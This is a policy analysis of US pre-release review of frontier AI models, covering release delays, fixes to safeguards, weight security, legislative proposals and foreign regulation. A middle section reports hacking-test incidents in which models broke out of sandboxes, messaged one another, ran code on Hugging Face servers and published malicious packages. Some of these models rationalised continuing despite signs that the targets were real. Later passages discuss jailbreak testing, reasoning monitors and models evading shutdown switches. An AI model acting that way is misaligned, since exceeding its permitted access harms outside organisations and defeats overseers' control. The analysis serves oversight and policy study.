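Trump withdrew the earlier version of the order amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The argument is that releasing American models later gives Chinese developers more time to catch up and win customers.

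The known delays are short compared with America's lead. In CAISI's results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is about four months (120 days) behind Anthropic at hacking. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 is about 11% of that lead, and the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 is about 16%. A full 30-day delay would be 25%. This comparison covers only hacking, and the lead may be shorter in other skills.

Scores on ExploitBench also suggest that two weeks would not have been enough to close the gap. China's Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American assessment, while OpenAI reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The testers may have used different settings, but the gap is much larger than that is likely to explain.

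Delays also don't necessarily accumulate. Suppose an American developer releases a model every two months, and a Chinese rival matches each one 120 days after its planned launch. If every American launch is 13 days late, each model has a lead of 107 days. The lead would shrink to 42 days by the sixth launch only if each delay also pushed back the start of work on the next model.

That could happen if the framework's reported limit on employees' access kept a developer from using one model to help build the next. It could also happen if engineers spent weeks answering officials' questions instead of doing other work, or if lost sales left less money for computing power. So far there's little sign of this at OpenAI, which launched Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 despite delaying Astra for its own safety work.

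A delay can even slow Chinese developers a little. They can't train their models on the answers of an American model they can't use, and a small group of vetted customers is less likely than the general public to help them do so. But OpenAI complained that the preview kept its best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners", some of whom protect systems that Chinese hackers might attack.

The June delay more clearly hurt OpenAI's position among American companies. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline on 26 June, when OpenAI had hoped to launch GPT-5.6, and returned on 1 July. OpenAI therefore lost about five days of general sales while its main competitor's best public model was unavailable. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, Fable was back, and Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released updated models that week, according to Axios.

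Customers may worry more about losing a model they already use than about waiting two weeks for a new one. A business can keep using GPT-5.5 until GPT-5.6 arrives, but one that had built its software on Fable 5 had to find a replacement overnight. An open-weight Chinese model might be weaker, but the US government can't switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own computers.

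## Have government requests changed how developers secure their models?

Government testers have found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and the companies have fixed them. US officials have also influenced who could use a few of the strongest models. There is much less evidence that the government has changed how developers protect model weights or how they keep a model inside the computer systems set up for testing it.

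An effect counts as documented if a developer or agency has described a specific change and linked it to government testing or a government request. It counts as plausible if the timing fits but the developer had other good reasons to act, and as unsupported if nothing public links the change to the government.

### Repairs to safeguards

The best evidence comes from 2025, when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute were testing models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of that computer and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but then built a combined attack that worked about half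 the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI had seen ChatGPT Agent before its launch but found these flaws while testing the released product, so a review that ended at launch might have missed them.

The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how long these fixes took, but the two teams met about once a week, and the institute retested the safeguards after OpenAI strengthened them. According to OpenAI, by the end of the testing, someone trying to develop a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that the company would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

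Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Both agencies tested several versions of the company's classifiers, some of them before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the agencies found. After one universal jailbreak it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that jailbreak. The company doesn't report how long any repair took, and it was still working on one recent finding when it published the account.

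These effects are documented, although most of the detail comes from the companies. CAISI confirmed in September 2025 that its work had led to "concrete security improvements", but both it and the AI Security Institute referred readers to the two companies' posts for the details. The companies chose which examples to publish, so outsiders don't know how many findings led to no change. Other testers might have found the same flaws later.

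The testers had much better access than an attacker would. Both companies gave them unfinished safeguards, versions of models with protections removed, and internal documents. Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access made testing faster, but it also means that some of the flaws would have been much harder for an attacker to find.

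Both companies also stress the value of working with testers over time. OpenAI says that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Its work with the British institute lasted about three months, whereas Order 14409 allows at most 30 days' access. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so a review under the order might not test safeguards in this way.

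Neither of the two documented cases from 2026 shows as clearly that security improved. According to Anthropic, CAISI had already thought highly of Fable 5's old safeguards, so the classifier that Anthropic added during the June shutdown may have been only a small improvement. The 19 days offline included negotiations, so they are a poor measure of how long the repair took.

OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 at officials' request in July. It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the changes made the model safer. They came from informal testing, since OpenAI acknowledges that the government was testing models before the federal framework was complete.

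### Control over who gets access

It is at most plausible that the government influenced developers' decisions to create trusted-partner programmes, because Anthropic started Project Glasswing before the order and OpenAI cited Astra's hacking ability when it limited that model.

Government influence on who can use the models is better documented, in Lutnick's list of approved users for Mythos 5 and in the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions reduced the number of people who could misuse the models, but they also kept the models from many defenders.

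A list of approved organisations is only a partial safeguard, because an employee at one of them could misuse the model or have a password stolen. Two months after Lutnick approved the list, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still developing security practices for partners that use Mythos 5.

The settlement that lifted the export controls also required Anthropic to detect and report misuse. Anthropic was already doing some of this. In November 2025 it publicly described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and said it had coordinated with the authorities.

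The settlement added the threat of renewed export controls. Anthropic's duties are documented, but it is plausible, not established, that the company now detects or reports more misuse than it otherwise would have. Neither side has published how quickly the company must report an attack, what counts as malicious, or how many reports it has made.

A reporting duty could also discourage openness. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. Anthropic disclosed serious incidents involving its own models a month after the settlement, which suggests that it had not become more secretive. But it did so publicly, and after OpenAI had disclosed an incident.

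### Protection of model weights

Good safeguards and careful selection of customers are no help if a thief copies the model's weights.

The White House first asked companies to protect their model weights in 2023. Seven developers made eight voluntary commitments that July, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. One commitment was to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which meant limiting access to staff who needed it, storing them securely and watching for insider threats.

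*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, examined whether the 16 companies had kept these promises. The researchers used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments and gave companies credit for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting weights, the average was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

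A zero means that the researchers found no public disclosure that earned credit. The company may still protect its weights, and may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. A high score doesn't prove good security either, because a company can publish an impressive policy and follow it badly. The study also has no comparable scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything, including weight security.

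Anthropic says its security team began a company-wide security effort in early April 2026, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless specifically allowed, which makes it harder to send stolen weights out. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

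These changes are substantial, but Anthropic describes them as its own initiative. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its security. The work began two months before Trump signed Order 14409, and much of it was complete before officials finished the framework in August.

OpenAI also tightened access to its weights over the summer. It attributes this to an accident during its own testing and to the expected abilities of Astra, not to a government request. The NSA has had instructions since June to help the industry secure advanced AI, so it may have given useful advice in private. But there is no public account of such advice, so the claim that the government affected weight security in 2026 is also unsupported.

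### Models that left their test environments

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's testers disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. In most cases, the models entered real organisations' systems.

The most serious containment failure happened at OpenAI, which was testing several models in July on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The models exploited flaws in that service to get online and leave messages for one another.

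Some of them then searched for answers to their tasks in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert eight days later. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

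OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. All three took place in an environment built by Irregular, an Israeli security-testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

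In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A wider search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

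Models from OpenAI and Meta also reached outside systems through Irregular's environment, according to the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says one of its models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, much as Opus 4.7 had done.

The British case was different because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to institute figures quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, states that the attempts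 failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

| Test environment | Models involved | How they reached the internet | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research systems | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploited flaws in a shared service | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Irregular | Four Claude models, and models from OpenAI and Meta | A connection left open by mistake | Anthropic for the Claude models; Irregular notified OpenAI |
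| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Testers switched access on | The institute's security team |

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models' aims and judgement were not the main problem. In September, after learning more, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that excused their actions and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

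Both companies then improved their containment. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it continuously. OpenAI paused some of its training, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and began monitoring the reasoning of its stronger models in training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, its staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

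The companies link these changes to the incidents, not to a request from the US government, so the claim that Order 14409 affected containment is unsupported. The British institute's disclosure could plausibly have contributed, since OpenAI promised to review all its outside testing the day after the institute told it what had happened.

### Would a hacking benchmark have caught this?

A benchmark like the one described in Order 14409 measures how well a model can break into computers when told to. The incidents depended more on whether the model respected the limits of its task and whether the environment could contain it if it didn't. In Anthropic's first three cases, the models mostly used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, which a model scoring below the NSA's threshold could also do. Officials would have learned from a high score that Mythos 5 could cause damage, but not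 that it would act more recklessly than another model with the same score.

The order would probably not have covered OpenAI's research model anyway, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

Even a developer's own tests can miss the problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether the target was real and had no permitted solution. In a test of this kind that it has since added, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.

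The number of runs also matters. In Anthropic's first review, six runs out of 141,006 attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. If a benchmark had 285 tasks and testers ran each of them five times, the chance of seeing at least one such attack at that rate would be

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,425 ≈ 6%.

In the British tests, models misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, testers would have a 97% chance of seeing the problem at least once in 40 runs. The British and Anthropic rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different models and many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection. But they suggest that testing under the right conditions can reveal more than repeating ordinary tasks thousands more times.

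Creating those conditions is risky unless the test uses a simulated internet, which a capable model may recognise as fake. Officials would also have to decide which version of a model to test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Officials would learn more about customers' use from testing the ordinary product, but more about the danger inside the company from testing the model without these protections.

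Impossible tasks seem to make the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages were among those 198. The makers of a classified benchmark could check that every ordinary task has a solution, and include a few impossible ones to see whether a model stops.

The NSA itself would also have to contain the models. Agencies usually keep classified networks separate from the internet, which should help. However, OpenAI also meant its sandboxes to be isolated, and the British case shows that government testers can misjudge the risk.

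### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the same day ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

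The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
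- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The Hugging Face incident shows how these layers might help. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but was not using it on the tests that went wrong. The company believes that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal checking team or an outside auditor could have noticed that the tests lacked this monitoring. A board committee might have acted on the signs that staff saw in May, if someone had passed them on.

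That last condition may be hard to meet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

None of the four layers gives a government agency a role, so the commitment does not extend the NSA's review. It also creates no legal duty. Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

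The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

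The outside audit is the most promising addition to the 2023 approach, because an auditor can examine controls that a company won't describe in public. Its value depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the audit. If only the board committee reads it, researchers who want to score the companies in a few years will again have to rely on what the companies publish.

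Some outside scrutiny had begun before the signing. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research published a report on how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had agreed to let METR investigate incidents involving Anthropic for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and confidential information. Both reviews followed accidents, so neither is evidence that the companies are carrying out the commitment.

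As of early December, no signatory is known to have published an audit under the commitment or named the required board committee, so any claim that the commitment has affected security is unsupported. A first outside audit at xAI or Nvidia would be better evidence of an effect than another METR review of a company that had already worked with METR.

Four of the six signatories to the White House agreement have since made a separate pledge. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with Microsoft, had accepted ten principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited companies to a meeting in Scotland.

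## Which changes to the review have been proposed?

Most proposals would keep government testing of frontier models but change who does it, publish more of the rules, or limit what officials can do with the results. Two bills in Congress deal mainly with safety reporting and emergency restrictions, and neither is known to have left committee. A difficulty for all the proposals is that developers have less reason to tell officials about a weakness if officials might respond by shutting the model down.

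### A shorter test without a penalty

The lightest proposal, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), appeared four weeks before Trump signed Order 14409. It suggested that developers give CAISI two or three weeks before general release to test any model with substantially new abilities, using published tests. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell CISA, which could use an existing emergency fund to help local governments, companies and others protect themselves.

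This would fill two gaps in the order. Developers could run the published tests themselves, and officials would know what to do about a bad result. Ball and Frazier give the example of a company releasing a model that is good at hacking days before an election. With some warning, CISA could help local election offices check their systems before the release.

One objection is that a developer could skip the test. Ball and Frazier reply that no company wants to be blamed for attacks by a model it kept from federal testers, and that cooperating may help it avoid stricter rules. A second, legal objection is that CISA's director could use the fund only after finding that a "specific significant incident" is likely to happen imminently, and a general increase in hacking ability may not be specific enough. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of such a model would probably count as a significant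 incident, but they don't fully address whether it would be specific enough.

Ball later moved away from the idea of testing individual models. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he now wants government-certified auditors to check whether each company follows its own published safety framework.

### Who should check the models?

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding outside assessors to the NSA's benchmarking process. They would come from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision on each model. The government already uses a similar process for cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials then decide whether agencies may use it.

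Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, accepts that another step would take time and money. She considers both manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income, but they do depend on the government. The Pentagon would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the centres would be better able to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

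Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

The Atlantic Council proposes a larger change to the agencies' roles. It wants Congress to make CAISI the lead evaluator, with CISA supplying information about threats. Under its plan, the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. In the Fable 5 case, CAISI reportedly thought highly of the safeguards, so the bureau might not have obtained that finding.

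CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director for this job. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence, and calls for involving researchers from outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies. The Atlantic Council supports using CAISI on the grounds that a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than a classified process. Both proposals could be adopted if CAISI led the work and had outside researchers repeat some of its tests.

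### What should it take to restrict a model?

The Atlantic Council's other two reforms concern restrictions on models already in use. It wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria and Congress to then write them into law. The criteria would cover which abilities trigger a review, how serious a fault has to be, how much notice a developer gets and how it can appeal. The Council wanted the first version of them in the August framework, but the administration kept that document secret.

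It also proposes that officials produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before they order a company to suspend public access. Four congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit alone would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days, but Congress would have seen the evidence by 14 June.

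The standard of harm may be too high for a hacking tool. If officials had to wait for attacks to begin, they could not act on a dangerous fault that nobody had exploited yet. The Council's general reply to such worries is that its rules would not stop the government from acting on a genuine threat. A standard of imminent harm would fit that aim better.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, and to require public disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model under any law. These protections would cover open-weight models too.

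The new power could leave developers better protected, even under an administration that the think tank accuses of punishing its enemies, because officials have already restricted models under export control law, which leaves little room for court review. The think tank also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. That would be difficult in practice, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law. The president could veto that law, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, whereas an automatic expiry date wouldn't require a vote.

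### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the more detailed of the two bills. They had drafted a Great American AI Act by early June, when OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July gave them another argument. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

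The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would place more duties on larger companies:

- All covered developers would publish a report on each new model by the time they released it. They would also report critical safety incidents, such as theft of the weights or loss of control over the model, within 72 hours.
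- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check every year that they followed it.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their protections were good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

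If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court.

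If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix Fable 5 before issuing the order, or explain in writing why there was no time. He would also have had to state the conditions for lifting the order. But Anthropic would not necessarily have got the model back sooner. If it had requested a hearing on 12 June, the department could have taken until 12 July to decide. Until there was a final order, a court could have heard only a claim that the law was unconstitutional. Anthropic's quickest route would have been to apply to have the order lifted. Lutnick would have had to answer within 14 days, by 26 June, but could have refused.

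The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around it by giving another reason. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, for instance, and the Pentagon said it doubted whether Claude would perform reliably. The bill tries to prevent this by applying the rule whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. A developer could argue in court that the official reason was a pretext, but that might be hard to prove.

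The bill does not require the government to test any model before release, so the review under Order 14409 could continue alongside it with the same secret threshold.

Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It also went to the science committee, and no later progress is known. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, although the sponsors could reintroduce it.

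### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day, and it faces the same deadline. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off particular users or shut a system down completely, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

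After an incident, the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Orders would not expire automatically, and defying one could cost up to $20 million a day.

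Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that a capable model might resist a shutdown by hiding its motives, copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. The bill partly deals with this by making interference with a shutdown a reportable incident, so officials would learn about the resistance but might still be unable to stop the model.

A more basic gap is that the bill's definition of an incident leaves out anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement. Congress could close the gap by including tests that affect outside systems.

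### How Europe and California regulate frontier models

The European Union and California already have binding laws. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under the law's original timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026.

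California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses a threshold ten times higher. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), so it already applied when Anthropic released Fable 5. Penalties can reach $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025).

| | Order 14409 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
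| Who decides? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; developers decide whether to take part | The European Commission, which can also add models below the computing threshold | Developers assess their own models; the state attorney general enforces the law |
| Is the threshold public? | No, it is a classified level of hacking ability | Yes, 10^25 training operations | Yes, 10^26 training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
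| What must a developer do? | Nothing, but it may offer access | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it; other duties continue after release | Publish the model report by release; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
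| What appeal exists? | None in the order | The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk and challenge Commission decisions in the EU courts | There is no official decision on release to appeal; the developer can contest a penalty in court |

Europe's and California's binding laws don't require official approval before release. But they don't give defenders early access to a dangerous model, which is one of the order's main purposes, so copying them would not entirely replace the review.

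California also covers models that developers use internally, which the order does not. Large developers must send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from these models, normally every three months. However, the state counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would not have qualified on that ground. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would be enough by itself.

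The federal bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. States would lose the freedom to experiment, but the federal duties would be stricter than California's in several ways. For example, developers would have to report incidents sooner and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

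### When telling the government is risky

A developer might keep quiet about a flaw if disclosing it has a higher expected cost than silence. Suppose it finds a flaw in a model's safeguards and expects that a shutdown would cost it $200 million. It thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will shut the model down if it tells them, and a 10% chance that they will hear about the flaw elsewhere and order a shutdown if it repairs the flaw quietly. The expected cost is then $40 million for disclosure and $20 million for silence.

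Congress could make silence more expensive with a fine. If the fine is F, silence has an expected cost of

0.1 × ($200 million + F),

which reaches $40 million only when F is $200 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, that would take 200 days. A single $1 million fine in California would add just $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. The government could get the same result without a fine by reducing the chance of a shutdown after disclosure from 20% to 10%.

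The Atlantic Council says that review thresholds should not depend on what companies volunteer, which is meant to protect developers that disclose a problem. One objection is that officials can't ignore a real danger just because the developer told them about it. They could repeat the test and act only on their own results. That would prevent hasty decisions, but they would still be testing for the problem because the developer had disclosed it.

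Ball and Frazier's scheme avoids most of the problem because a bad result leads to help for defenders rather than a sanction against the developer. They recognise that developers may also fear leaks, and say CISA should protect developers' information as carefully as it protects reports from private security researchers. But a promise of confidentiality from CAISI's testers would do little to reassure developers if the commerce secretary could read the testers' findings and then send the developer an export control letter.

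The developer could also get something in return for openness. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. However, a victim might then have nobody worth suing, and certifiers might compete for business by being lenient. Government oversight is meant to prevent such leniency, but it wouldn't compensate the victim.

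The reforms from the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for American Progress would help less directly. Independent assessors could correct an exaggerated finding, and a court could overturn an unjustified restriction, so developers would have less to fear from disclosure. However, neither proposal limits how officials may use what a developer tells them, and winning in court after several weeks offline would not recover the lost sales.

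The FRONTIER Act relies more on compulsion. It would require incident reports and give verifiers of the largest developers access to unredacted records and staff. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and one that missed serious problems could lose its licence. A developer might look less hard for flaws to avoid having to report them. To counter this, verifiers would also judge how well the company monitors risks, so poor testing would itself count as a deficiency.

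Under the AI Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure could reduce a company's fine but would not protect the company from a shutdown order, and the incident report could give officials the evidence they need to issue one. California exempts incident reports from its public records law but lets state officials pass them to the federal government, so the Commerce Department might still contact a developer that reported a problem to the state.

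American pilots have stronger protection. Since 1976 they have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, which generally can't use a report to punish them unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Anonymous reports wouldn't work as well in AI because there are so few frontier developers, and a government could hardly promise not to act on a catastrophic flaw.

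The FRONTIER Act would usually give a developer a chance to fix a problem before a provisional order, whether the developer had reported the problem or hidden it. A narrower promise might work, in which Congress guarantees a fixed repair period to developers that report a flaw themselves, except when there is immediate danger to life.
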